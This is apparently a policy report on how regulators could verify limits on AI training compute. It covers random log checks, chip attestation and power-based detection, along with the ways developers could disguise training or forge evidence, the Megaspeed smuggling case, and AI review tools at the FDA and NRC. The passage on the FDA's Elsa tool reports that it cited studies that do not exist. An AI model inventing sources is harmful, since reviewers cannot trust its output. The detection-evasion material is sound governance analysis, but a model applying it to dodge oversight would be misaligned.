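If 1% of the log's entries are false, checking 299 entries at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, however long the log is. With one entry per eight-chip server per hour, the 100,000-chip site would produce about 110 million entries a year. If each check took four staff hours, the 299 checks would take about 1,200 hours, or two thirds of one employee's year. The number of staff therefore need not grow with the number of chips.

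The formula assumes that a check always detects a false entry. If checks detect only half of them, the regulator needs 598 checks for the same chance of finding one. If the developer can forge entries that pass every test, no number of checks will help. The developer must also hand over a fingerprint of the whole log before the regulator chooses the sample. Otherwise, the developer could correct the chosen entries before they are checked. Entries that cover more chip-hours need a proportionally higher chance of selection, since a developer could otherwise hide a run in a few very large entries.

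A fixed cap weakens the result somewhat, because a bigger developer can hide the same run in a smaller share of its log. To hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with 100,000 chips would have to falsify 8% of the year's chip-hours, and the regulator would need 37 checks. A developer with a million chips would have to falsify only 0.8%, and the regulator would need 377. If the smaller developer admits it cannot explain 3% of its chip-hours, false entries have to cover only the other 5%, and the regulator needs 60 checks instead of 37. Even so, checking five developers with a million chips each would take 1,885 checks, which at four hours each is the work of about four employees.

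A regulator may run short of computing power before it runs short of staff. If each of the 377 checks meant re-running an hour of a 10,000-chip job, a trusted cluster of 500 chips would need about 314 days to finish them.

Checks on a model that serves customers need much less computation, because the regulator can re-run a few of the customers' requests. But the answers may differ for innocent reasons. Chips round numbers, so the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Some models also process a request differently depending on which other requests arrive with it. Baker and colleagues recommend re-running whole batches with the same random settings and using whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition does not change the result. They estimate that storing the requests would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing them. The requests might contain medical records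 or trade secrets, so the developer would need a secure place to keep them and a rule for deleting them.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible evidence into six layers. If fully developed, each could detect violations largely independently of the others, so a developer would have to defeat several at once.

| Layer | How it works | Does it need new chips? | Does it need people on site? |
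|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Chips sign records of their own work | Probably, since many current chips are not secure enough | Yes, to check sampled chips for tampering |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data that passes between chips | No, but the strongest versions need redesigned network hardware | Yes, to install and inspect the taps |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, temperature or radio emissions, and trusted chips re-run samples of the work | No | Yes, to install the sensors and inspect their seals |
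| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | No | At an office nearby, not in the data centre |
| Interviews | Officials question employees and compare their answers | No | Yes, but rarely among the machines |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants and intercepted communications | No | No inspectors |

Sensors and taps may save fewer visits than expected. For treaties, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the devices' records on site under the owner's supervision, because a device with an outside connection could be used for spying or sabotage. A national regulator could perhaps persuade its own companies to accept an encrypted link. Otherwise, someone would have to travel to every site to collect the data.

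The layers that rely on employees are ready now and take few staff hours. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and a large secret run would probably need help from at least some people in such a group. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office the regulator controls, each for the same length of time, so that the company cannot tell who reported something. Half-hour visits from 300 employees would take 150 hours of an interviewer's time. A company could still confine the secret to a few loyal people, and fewer people will need to know it as AI takes over more of the engineering.

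Scher and Thiergart consider a limit on network connections especially promising for sites that only serve customers. Inspectors would check that chips were in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. Text is small enough to pass through the slow connection, but the updates that chips exchange during training are too large.

In a hypothetical example, each group of chips is allowed to send up to 10 megabytes per second. If each chip produces 1,000 words or word fragments per second, the group needs about half a megabyte per second to send them. Sending one full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take more than two days, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. A group working alone would need about 62 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

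Such a limit would require the regulator to guard the cables, but not to see any code or explain each chip-hour. The limit would become less effective as developers learned to train with fewer and smaller exchanges.

### Telling training from customer service

A regulator could leave out much of the log if it could tell from outside whether a chip was training a model or running a finished one (*inference*). Training leaves physical traces. After running the model on each batch of data, the chips calculate how to change its weights, which takes about twice as much computation as running the model on that batch, and then update the weights. In a large training run, thousands of chips also pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls.

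Three studies look for these traces at different distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, and in each of five rounds they devised ways to disguise training and then taught their software to recognise them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on an entire data centre's power supply.

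| Study | Main result | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work | 92.2% on average for disguises new to the software; 43–87% when the evader had studied an earlier version of it |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% for three disguises new to the software; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
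| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | 27% detected in five minutes for the best disguise, but 87% within a day |

The disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect mixes a lot of inference with small updates to a few added weights. Their extra rule checks for the brief dip in power that the update causes. The disguises they tested reduced the developer's training speed by between 28% and 69%. In the data-centre study, the best disguise varied the amount of work between updates, and in a small test it required 93% more computation to train an equally good model. The extra computation also helps the accounting, because it widens the gap that the run leaves from 8% to about 15% of the site's year.

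Rahman and Tajdari's method is the cheapest, but it works only if nobody can forge the readings. A developer that owns its chips controls the software that reports those readings. A cloud company monitoring a customer does not have this problem, because the customer cannot change what the machine reports to its owner. A regulator could therefore require cloud companies to use such software well before chips can report readings securely.

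As with the current sensor, staff could not follow up every alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's software mistook about 3% of other work for training. At a site with 100,000 honest chips, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them in any half-minute. The data-centre study's false-alarm rate of 1% every five minutes would mean about three false alarms a day at each site, or almost 60 across 20 sites. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a rule that combines a day's results and raises a false alarm on about one day in a thousand. Across 20 sites, that would be one false alarm every seven weeks, which one official could easily handle.

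The data-centre results are the most useful for a regulator but have the weakest evidence, because all the power readings came from a model. A real site could have batteries that smooth out the rise and fall in power. The meter would also respond to permitted training and fine-tuning, so it suits sites whose owners say they do no training.

Experiments on network data alone lag behind those on power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that records everything entering and leaving a data centre. The tap is meant to stop a developer from taking the results of hidden work out of the building, but it does not directly detect the work.

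### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it on those that score well. Making the attempts is inference. If inference takes 80% of the chip-hours, software that recognises every training update will still count only a fifth of the run's chip-hours. Network limits don't solve this, because the developer can send the attempts as ordinary text to a training cluster elsewhere.

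Rahman and Tajdari similarly hid training among up to 20 times as much inference, or updated a model while it appeared to be serving users. The software from the previous round recognised only 48–57% of this training. After learning from other disguises, it recognised 87–100%. This shows only that software can find the updates, and doesn't show which of the surrounding inference belongs to the run.

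Ansari warns that rules may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference, partly because models also gain ability from extra computation while in use. A law could count against the cap all inference whose results a developer later trains on. The log would then have to record where each model's output went, and the regulator would have to trace data through the company's systems, which power meters cannot do.

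A limit on how many chips a developer may own would be far easier to enforce. As Baker and colleagues point out, the regulator would only have to verify that there were no undeclared chips, and could ignore what the declared ones did. This would save nearly all the work on logs, but it would restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

### Hidden and scattered chips

Accounting covers only the chips on the list. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 7,900 chips for a year, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 800. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, more than 80 times the number needed for the larger run.

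Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Two of them would be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If the law exempted sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, a developer could use eight exempt sites instead. The regulator therefore has to add up chip-hours by developer, not by site, and include small sites in its register. Random checks of the log still take little work when the chips are spread out, but visits take more because inspectors have to see each site at least occasionally.

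Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so a regulator can record them at the factory and then check random samples of them until their owners destroy them. Baker and colleagues list satellite images, records from suppliers of cooling and power equipment, and inspections of suspicious buildings as ways to find chips that are already missing. They also suggest checking a building's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to make it harder to add a hidden room. These methods depend on investigators and could miss a well-disguised site. A developer will choose whichever route the regulator watches least, so counting chip-hours precisely at known sites has limited value while thousands of chips are missing from the register.

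### A cap that weakens every year

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation, so a fixed cap permits more capable models each year. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could use 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that once took 10²⁶. To keep the same models out of reach, lawmakers would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 1% of the year's chip-hours at the 100,000-chip site. The developer would have to explain 99% of its chip-hours instead of 92%, and the regulator would need 301 random checks instead of 37. If the developer had four times as many chips by then, the regulator would need about 1,200 checks.

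At four hours each, the extra checks would take only two or three more employees. Precision is the greater obstacle, because none of the methods for estimating a job's chip-hours comes close to an error of 1% or less. Baker and colleagues conclude that such rules cannot indefinitely keep AI models from gaining a particular ability. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. Governments that needed more time could also restrict the manufacture and purchase of chips, which Baker and colleagues describe as costly.

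## Nvidia as seller, key-holder and source of evidence

Location checks, workload certificates and automatic accounts let a regulator rely less on data-centre operators by relying more on the company that made their chips. For most AI chips that company is Nvidia, which has five roles at once.

| Nvidia's role | What the regulator takes on trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the chip | The chip protects its keys and has no hidden functions | One flaw exposes every chip of that model |
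| Places and certifies the identity key | Each certificate belongs to one real chip, and nobody kept a copy of the key | Another machine answers with a copied key |
| Signs the firmware | Signed firmware reports truthfully | One bad update changes the reports of every chip that installs it |
| Confirms attestations | A "pass" means the chip runs approved firmware | An error or outage affects every check |
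| Sells the chips | The sales records are complete | The records miss chips that partners sold on |

Nobody has shown that Nvidia misused its keys or its confirmation service, but a regulator could hardly detect misuse from outside. Even if the company acted honestly, a thief, a corrupt employee or a secret government order could lead to misuse. Nvidia's incentives are also mixed. It loses a customer whenever a check exposes smuggling, but it could lose access to whole markets if officials decided that it had ignored smuggling.

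### The Megaspeed affair

The problems so far have involved the last row of the table. C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. It adds that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Investigators in two countries are examining whether some of Megaspeed's servers were sent on to prohibited destinations.

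The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents made an end-use check that month and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments do not give the result of the check. They promise action against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but do not say they have found any.

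Singapore's police had started a separate inquiry in February 2025 into suspected false declarations about servers that companies had exported through Singapore to Malaysia (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026, *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*). In February 2026 they concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed such an offence, but they gave her a stern warning for knowingly understating her role in the company. Their inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues.

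Nvidia had meanwhile made its own checks and told officials and reporters what it found. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out these statements alongside Bloomberg's reporting.

| What Nvidia said | What Bloomberg reported |
|---|---|
| It banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from parts that Commerce later allowed | Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 |
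| It gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners | The count was 50,000 chips too low |
| Its inventory checks found everything in place (November 2025), and further warehouses held the missing hardware (December 2025) | Nvidia did not give the number of chips it found there |
| It had visited eight data-centre operators | Two of the eight said they had no Megaspeed hardware |

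None of this proves smuggling. The trade records show chips arriving in Malaysia, not leaving it, and Megaspeed could have bought them from a server maker or reseller without Nvidia's knowledge. A count of indirect sales can also be wrong if partners misreport them. But Nvidia's statements are hard to reconcile. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and been told no. By its later account, however, the ban was already five months old.

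The evidence of diversion grew stronger in late November 2026, but it remains incomplete. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) describes reports of a GB300 rack in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia. If both accounts are right, somebody moved a restricted machine to China. But such a rack holds 72 AI chips, so the reports don't account for tens of thousands of chips.

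The US Commerce Department has acted against Megaspeed on suspicion alone. It put the company on its Entity List, which cuts it off from American semiconductors, as Revell reports in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). In the rule, the department cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

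Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it thought was doing so. Both statements are about belief, so they would be true even if diversion had taken place unnoticed. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he went further in person, saying he did think people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, but senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing its board members.

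The hearing also covered Huang's affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He told the senators that he had not believed she was a spy and had given her no confidential information. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) notes that neither the US nor Singapore has confirmed that a foreign intelligence service targeted him. Even if none did, the case exposes a weakness for regulators, because the head of the company that vouches for the chips had a private relationship with the head of a customer under investigation, and no signed attestation could have revealed that.

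An error of 50,000 chips would be serious under a compute cap. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second assumed in the earlier examples, that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. To catch such an error, a regulator would need serial numbers from Nvidia, the server makers and the importers, so that software could compare their lists. It would also need the legal power to demand those numbers. Singapore's police have repeatedly asked US authorities since July 2025 for help getting information from Supermicro, an American server maker. They say they have received little.

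### What Fleet Intelligence can verify

In his statement to the Senate, Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, while conceding that no company could stop it alone. Nvidia's technical description of the software shows how much of the checking happens inside the company:

1. The customer installs a small program on each server. It can read the chips' power use, temperature, errors and settings but cannot change them.
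2. The program asks each chip for measurements of its firmware. The chip signs them with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia.
3. The program sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware.
4. The service returns a pass or a fail. It repeats the check daily, or whenever the customer asks.

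A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip is running unaltered Nvidia firmware, but no evidence that the firmware is sound, because Nvidia supplies both the firmware and the values it has to match.

The evidence on location is weaker. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reports that the software estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as locating a computer by its IP address. This usually identifies the country, but errors are common enough that an official would want a second source before accusing anyone.

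Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia could not use the software to switch off chips that had reached China, though the data might help the company work out how they got there.

When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it was optional. A year later, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use it and that it would keep visiting customers' sites to confirm that its products were still there. The company evidently does not think the software can replace those visits. So far, Fleet Intelligence covers only about 100,000 chips worldwide. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports would amount to about the same number, at the roughly $45,000 per chip that the Malaysian records imply.

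In a BIS audit, the evidence from Fleet Intelligence would pass through the customer and Nvidia, which both have an interest in the result. BIS would do better to send each chip its own random number and collect the signed reply directly. The customer could then neither edit the report nor leave out failures. BIS would still need Nvidia's certificates to recognise the chip, but it would not have to rely on either party to relay the chip's reply.

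### What an owner with a screwdriver can do

All of this assumes that a chip's owner cannot extract its secrets. In 2025 two academic teams showed that this assumption can fail for the server processors that work beside AI chips. *Battering RAM*, from KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities, defeated the memory protection of Intel and AMD trusted execution environments with equipment that cost about $50. *TEE.fail*, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company, obtained keys that such processors use to sign attestations, for less than $1,000. With these keys, an attacker can make unprotected software look protected. The forged attestations also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies partly on the processor next to the AI chip.

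Neither team extracted the identity key from an Nvidia chip, so the results do not show that anybody can fake a ping. They cast more doubt on workload certificates, because those depend on the whole machine reporting its software accurately.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of their products' protections. This is reasonable for their ordinary customers. A bank that rents a server wants protection from other tenants and hackers, and can expect the cloud company to control physical access. But a regulator wants to check the company that controls that access, so somebody other than the chipmaker has to prevent physical access or detect it afterwards.

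That again requires staff. Posting one guard around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or nearly five full-time employees. Guarding 20 data centres would take 97, which would wipe out almost any saving. Seals would require far fewer people. If two officials spent a week at each site every quarter inspecting seals and a sample of machines, the 80 visits would take 6,400 hours a year, or between three and four employees. Using the company's own guards would add nothing to the regulator's headcount, but they work for the party under suspicion.

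Seals reveal tampering only after it has happened, and the developer may have finished a training run by then. Three months between visits is longer than the 58 days in the Megaspeed calculation. A regulator could shorten the interval at random, as nuclear inspectors do, but this would require more travel.

### Keys that outlive their mathematics

A key can also be compromised without anyone touching the chip. The identity keys in Nvidia's H100 generation use elliptic-curve cryptography, which today's computers cannot break, but a large enough quantum computer could work out a chip's secret key from its public one. Anyone with such a computer could then impersonate any chip in the register.

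The US National Security Agency (NSA), which sets cryptographic rules for the government's most sensitive systems, has published a schedule for moving to algorithms that should resist quantum computers. New equipment for those systems must generally support these algorithms from 1 January 2027. The agency has urged suppliers to change firmware signing first and to finish by 2030. Firmware signatures are urgent because everything else on a chip depends on them and they are hard to change later.

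Ordinary software can switch to a new algorithm with an update. But a chip checks its first piece of firmware with instructions and a key that the manufacturer fixed in the circuits so that attackers couldn't replace them, which means the manufacturer can't replace them either. Nvidia could load a second, quantum-resistant identity key onto chips already in use, but each chip would have to use its old key to authenticate the new one, so the switch is safe only if it happens before the old key can be broken.

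A regulator should record which algorithm each chip uses and decide in advance when to stop accepting old algorithms. After that date, staff would have to inspect the chips that still use them by hand or order the owners to retire those chips. Old workload certificates would also lose value as evidence, since a forger could backdate new ones. The regulator can prevent this at little cost by storing a fingerprint of every certificate on the day it arrives.

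### China's questions about the H20

Governments worry about chips on their territory that a foreign regulator can query remotely. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with US export limits. The agency cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and asked Nvidia to explain the risks and supply documents. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer argued publicly that a kill switch would endanger every user, because hackers would look for it too. In December the company repeated that its AI chips have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

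China published no evidence for its suspicion, and it had other reasons to discourage purchases, such as building up its own chip industry. The episode is therefore poor evidence about the H20, but better evidence about how governments will respond. A proposal in Washington for a location requirement was enough to make China demand an explanation, and Nvidia could offer little more than assurances because outsiders cannot inspect most of its firmware.

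Friendlier countries may accept more. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs states that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, yet it let BIS carry out its check at Megaspeed on a voluntary basis. A ping that shows only a chip's location might be acceptable on similar terms. Permits that Washington could refuse to renew would be much harder to accept, because they are the kill switch that Nvidia said it had not built. Each government that refused would leave BIS with more sites to visit in person.

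### Five ways to rely less on the manufacturer

**Open designs.** Petrie and colleagues want rival states to be able to examine the whole design of the guarantee processor, and nobody to be able to trigger its tamper response remotely. That would answer the Chinese complaint better than a denial does. But publishing a design doesn't prove that a chip was built to it, and the researchers add that every party would have to be satisfied that the supply chain is secure. Somebody therefore has to take sample chips apart and compare them with the drawings. Fleet Intelligence is only partly open. Anyone can read the code of the program that customers install, but Nvidia owns the service that decides whether a chip passes.

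A signing key can be split so that, for example, any three of five holders must agree before a chip accepts new firmware. If each holder had a 5% chance of being corrupt or careless, independently of the others, the chance that at least three were would be about 0.12%. That figure would not hold for five American companies that one court could order to cooperate, because they would not be independent. Holders in several countries would be safer but slower to approve an urgent repair. Splitting the key also achieves little if the holders sign whatever Nvidia sends them, so each needs engineers who can read firmware. For chips already sold, Nvidia would have to divide its existing key, and nobody could verify that it had kept no copy.

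Tiny manufacturing variations make each chip behave slightly differently. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, ICML 2026) proposes identifying chips by these differences instead of by a stored key, which an attacker with physical access might extract. In small-scale tests, the method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy.

A national register would need far stronger evidence. Suppose one in a million comparisons between different chips gives a false match. Checking a reply against the one chip it supposedly came from would then be very reliable, but comparing an unknown chip with 100,000 registered ones would produce a false match almost 10% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent comparisons without a mistake. Researchers would also have to show that the fingerprint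 survives years of heat and wear, and that an ordinary computer can't imitate it. Someone also has to record each fingerprint when the chip is new, and if Nvidia did that, the regulator would be relying on Nvidia again.

A regulator could verify attestations on its own server instead of Nvidia's. Intel already offers something close to this in its Trust Authority service. According to Intel, its local verifier replaces the request to Nvidia's attestation service but still gets reference values and certificate status from that service. This protects against some outages and prevents Nvidia from returning a false "pass" directly, but Nvidia could get the same result by putting bad firmware on the approved list. A regulator could reduce that risk by archiving every list it receives and comparing its copies with those of other governments, so that Nvidia could not give one of them a different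 version unnoticed.

Firmware is short compared with most software, which makes it a good candidate for *formal verification*, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Such proofs used to take too much work for regular use. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write much of a proof, which should make verifying firmware far less work.

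This is the most promising of the five for an agency with few staff. A small, well-tested program can check a proof, so it would not matter if an AI model from a company the agency regulates had written the proof. Officials would only have to read the statement being proved, which may be a few pages long even when the code is thousands of lines. They would have to read it carefully, because a proof that the firmware cannot crash with a memory error, for example, would be useful but would not show that a chip reports its chip-hours accurately. A proof also assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly, which an attacker with physical access tries to prevent. Nvidia would also have to open its firmware, or at least let a trusted laboratory confirm that the code in the proof is the code on the chip.

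### The specialists a regulator would need

None of these remedies is something a general inspector could assess. A small team for an agency that relied on chips' reports might look like this:

| Specialist | Number | What they would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security engineers | 2 | Seals, tampering, new physical attacks, laboratory reports on sample chips |
| Firmware engineers | 2 | Updates before the agency approves them, and whether the published code matches what chips run |
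| Cryptographer | 1 | Who holds the keys, and when to retire an algorithm |
| Formal verification specialist | 1 | Whether a proof covers the property that the law requires |
| Statistician | 1 | Error rates of fingerprints and location checks |
| Forensic accountant | 1 | Whether the sales records of Nvidia, its partners and its customers agree |

The figure of eight people is illustrative and doesn't come from any agency. Their 14,400 hours a year count as fixed hours in the staffing formula, because a firmware update takes as long to review for ten thousand chips as for a million. In the earlier 200-site example, pings reduced the staff for location checks from about nine people to three. Hiring eight people for that purpose alone would more than cancel the saving of about six. The team makes sense only if several mechanisms or several agencies share it.

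An agency could hire private laboratories for some of the work, but few people have these skills, and many of them already work for chipmakers or their suppliers. The agency would still need enough expertise of its own to know when a laboratory's report was wrong. The accountant would be the easiest of the eight to recruit and, judging by the Megaspeed affair, the one to hire first.

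## AI review at the US drug and nuclear regulators

Chips and meters can supply evidence about compute, but somebody still has to read what developers file. Since 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, have used AI models to help read companies' filings. Both agencies receive long technical applications from companies that know more about the product than the agency does, as a frontier AI regulator would. Both lost many of their staff at about the time they introduced the tools.

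### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA launched Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, on 2 June 2025, four weeks early. Its first uses include summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, writing code for databases and speeding up the review of clinical protocols, the plans for trials in patients (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule*). The agency also uses AI to suggest which factories to inspect.

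Elsa runs on Amazon's cloud service for government agencies, according to *FDA's new 'Elsa' AI set to expedite clinical protocol reviews* (Buntz, 2025). Press reports at the launch identified its underlying model as Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic.

The FDA promised that documents would stay inside the agency and that the models would not train on data from drug companies. The agency was less clear about how far reviewers may rely on the output. The law firm Hogan Lovells asks in *FDA launches “Elsa” AI tool to aid drug approvals* whether Elsa is mainly for clerical work or also for scientific review, and whether it could carry information from one company's application into the review of another's, which the law restricts. Buntz reports that some drug and device makers have asked the agency to keep their submissions out of Elsa.

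### Six minutes for a task, ten months for a decision

In the launch video, Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said a reviewer had told him that a task that used to take two to three days now took six minutes. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a speedup of 160 to 240 times. The figure comes from one reviewer's account of an unnamed task, and Makary was promoting the tool when he repeated it.

Other staff gave mixed accounts. A reviewer who had started testing Elsa told Al-Faruque that its answers seemed accurate. Others told the news site STAT that the agency had rushed the launch and exaggerated what the tool could do. Asked about large savings in review time, one employee told POLITICO, "We aren't anywhere near this." In July 2025 CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa cite studies that do not exist and misdescribe real ones, so they had to recheck its work.

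Elsa can save time even if a reviewer checks every reference. Suppose it writes a summary with 60 references in six minutes, and the reviewer needs five minutes to look up each one. The task then takes a little over five hours, 11 to 19 hours less than before. Looking up the references would expose an invented study, but not a side effect that the summary left out. To find omissions, the reviewer has to read the original documents, which was most of the work before Elsa.

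A faster task may also do little for the date of the decision. The FDA normally has ten months to decide on a standard application, or about 210 working days. Specialists in chemistry, statistics and medicine work on it in parallel, so only some of the steps determine when the review ends:

**Share of decision time saved = time saved on the longest chain of steps ÷ total time to the decision**

When the steps of a drug review happen one after another, saving two and a half days on one step shortens the review by about 1%. Twenty such savings would shorten it by nearly a quarter. But if they were all in the statisticians' work while the doctors were still reading the application, the company might get its decision no sooner.

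Sometimes the longest step in a review is waiting for someone with the authority to sign the approval, which a summarising tool cannot do. *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* (Claud and Butler, 2025) cites press reports that reviews had stalled in the spring of 2025 largely because the drug centre lacked senior leaders.

For headcount, though, the staff hours a review takes matter more than the date it finishes. If a tool saves the statisticians 50 days on one application, they can spend those days on others, even if the first is decided no sooner. An agency needs to measure both hours and dates, because faster decisions can also come from overtime or from postponing other work.

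### Fewer reviewers and the same deadlines

The government cut about 3,500 FDA jobs in April 2025, and more people left afterwards. RAPS's *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop* reports that the drug centre had a net loss of 1,093 employees in the fiscal year that ended that September, after gaining 259 the year before. The centre for biological products, such as vaccines, lost another 224. According to BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA*, the drug centre's staff shrank by 13% between June and September, when 746 people left and six joined.

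Review times nevertheless held steady over 2025 as a whole, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, though the consultancy adds that the agency had far less margin for error. In the third quarter, the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines, against an average of 4%, according to an analysis by the bank RBC Capital Markets described in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. One quarter is a small sample, but it was also the quarter in which the drug centre lost so many people.

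Steady review times can hide lost capacity. Drug companies pay fees in return for review deadlines, so the FDA has a reason to protect those deadlines at the expense of other work. In April 2025, BioCentury's *Layoffs, lack of access to journals slow response to Vanda CRL appeal* (2025) predicted that the agency would do this and that meetings with companies and advice to them would suffer. BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025) reports that by November, company leaders were complaining of slower contact with the agency and poorer guidance on early trials. These complaints fit the prediction, but they are anecdotal, and most of the leaders spoke anonymously.

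The FDA's staff shortage has continued since the officials who promoted Elsa left. Makary and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had both left by July 2026, when Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the acting commissioner still called AI a top priority. The number of AI uses that the FDA reports rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, but that number does not measure hours saved. In December 2025 the agency announced plans for AI agents to support reviews and inspections. In November 2026 it still had more than 1,000 open jobs, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*.

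Many of those who left were managers with decades of experience who took early retirement. An interviewee told PharmaVoice that such managers were the ones who could find a way forward for unusual applications. A frontier AI regulator would receive many such applications, since each generation of models may have abilities that no regulator has assessed.

### Eighteen months for a reactor

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to set fixed deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for extensions of existing licences. The agency applied the new schedules at once, but it is still rewriting the rules behind them, and its chairman expects that work to last "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

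Meanwhile, the NRC had a net loss of about 500 people in two years, most through voluntary retirement, according to GAO's September 2026 audit, *Nuclear Power*. In the six months to March 2026, the agency hired 17 people and lost 289, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. One of its commissioners told senators in May that many of those leaving were senior experts and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting another 196 full-time jobs (FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*).

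In 2024, Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly and pay them more. GAO found that the NRC had used neither power by July 2026, partly because it first wanted to finish a planning tool that would show which staff it needed, and the tool was late. Like the Bureau of Industry and Security, the NRC is therefore automating work without a finished estimate of the staff the work requires.

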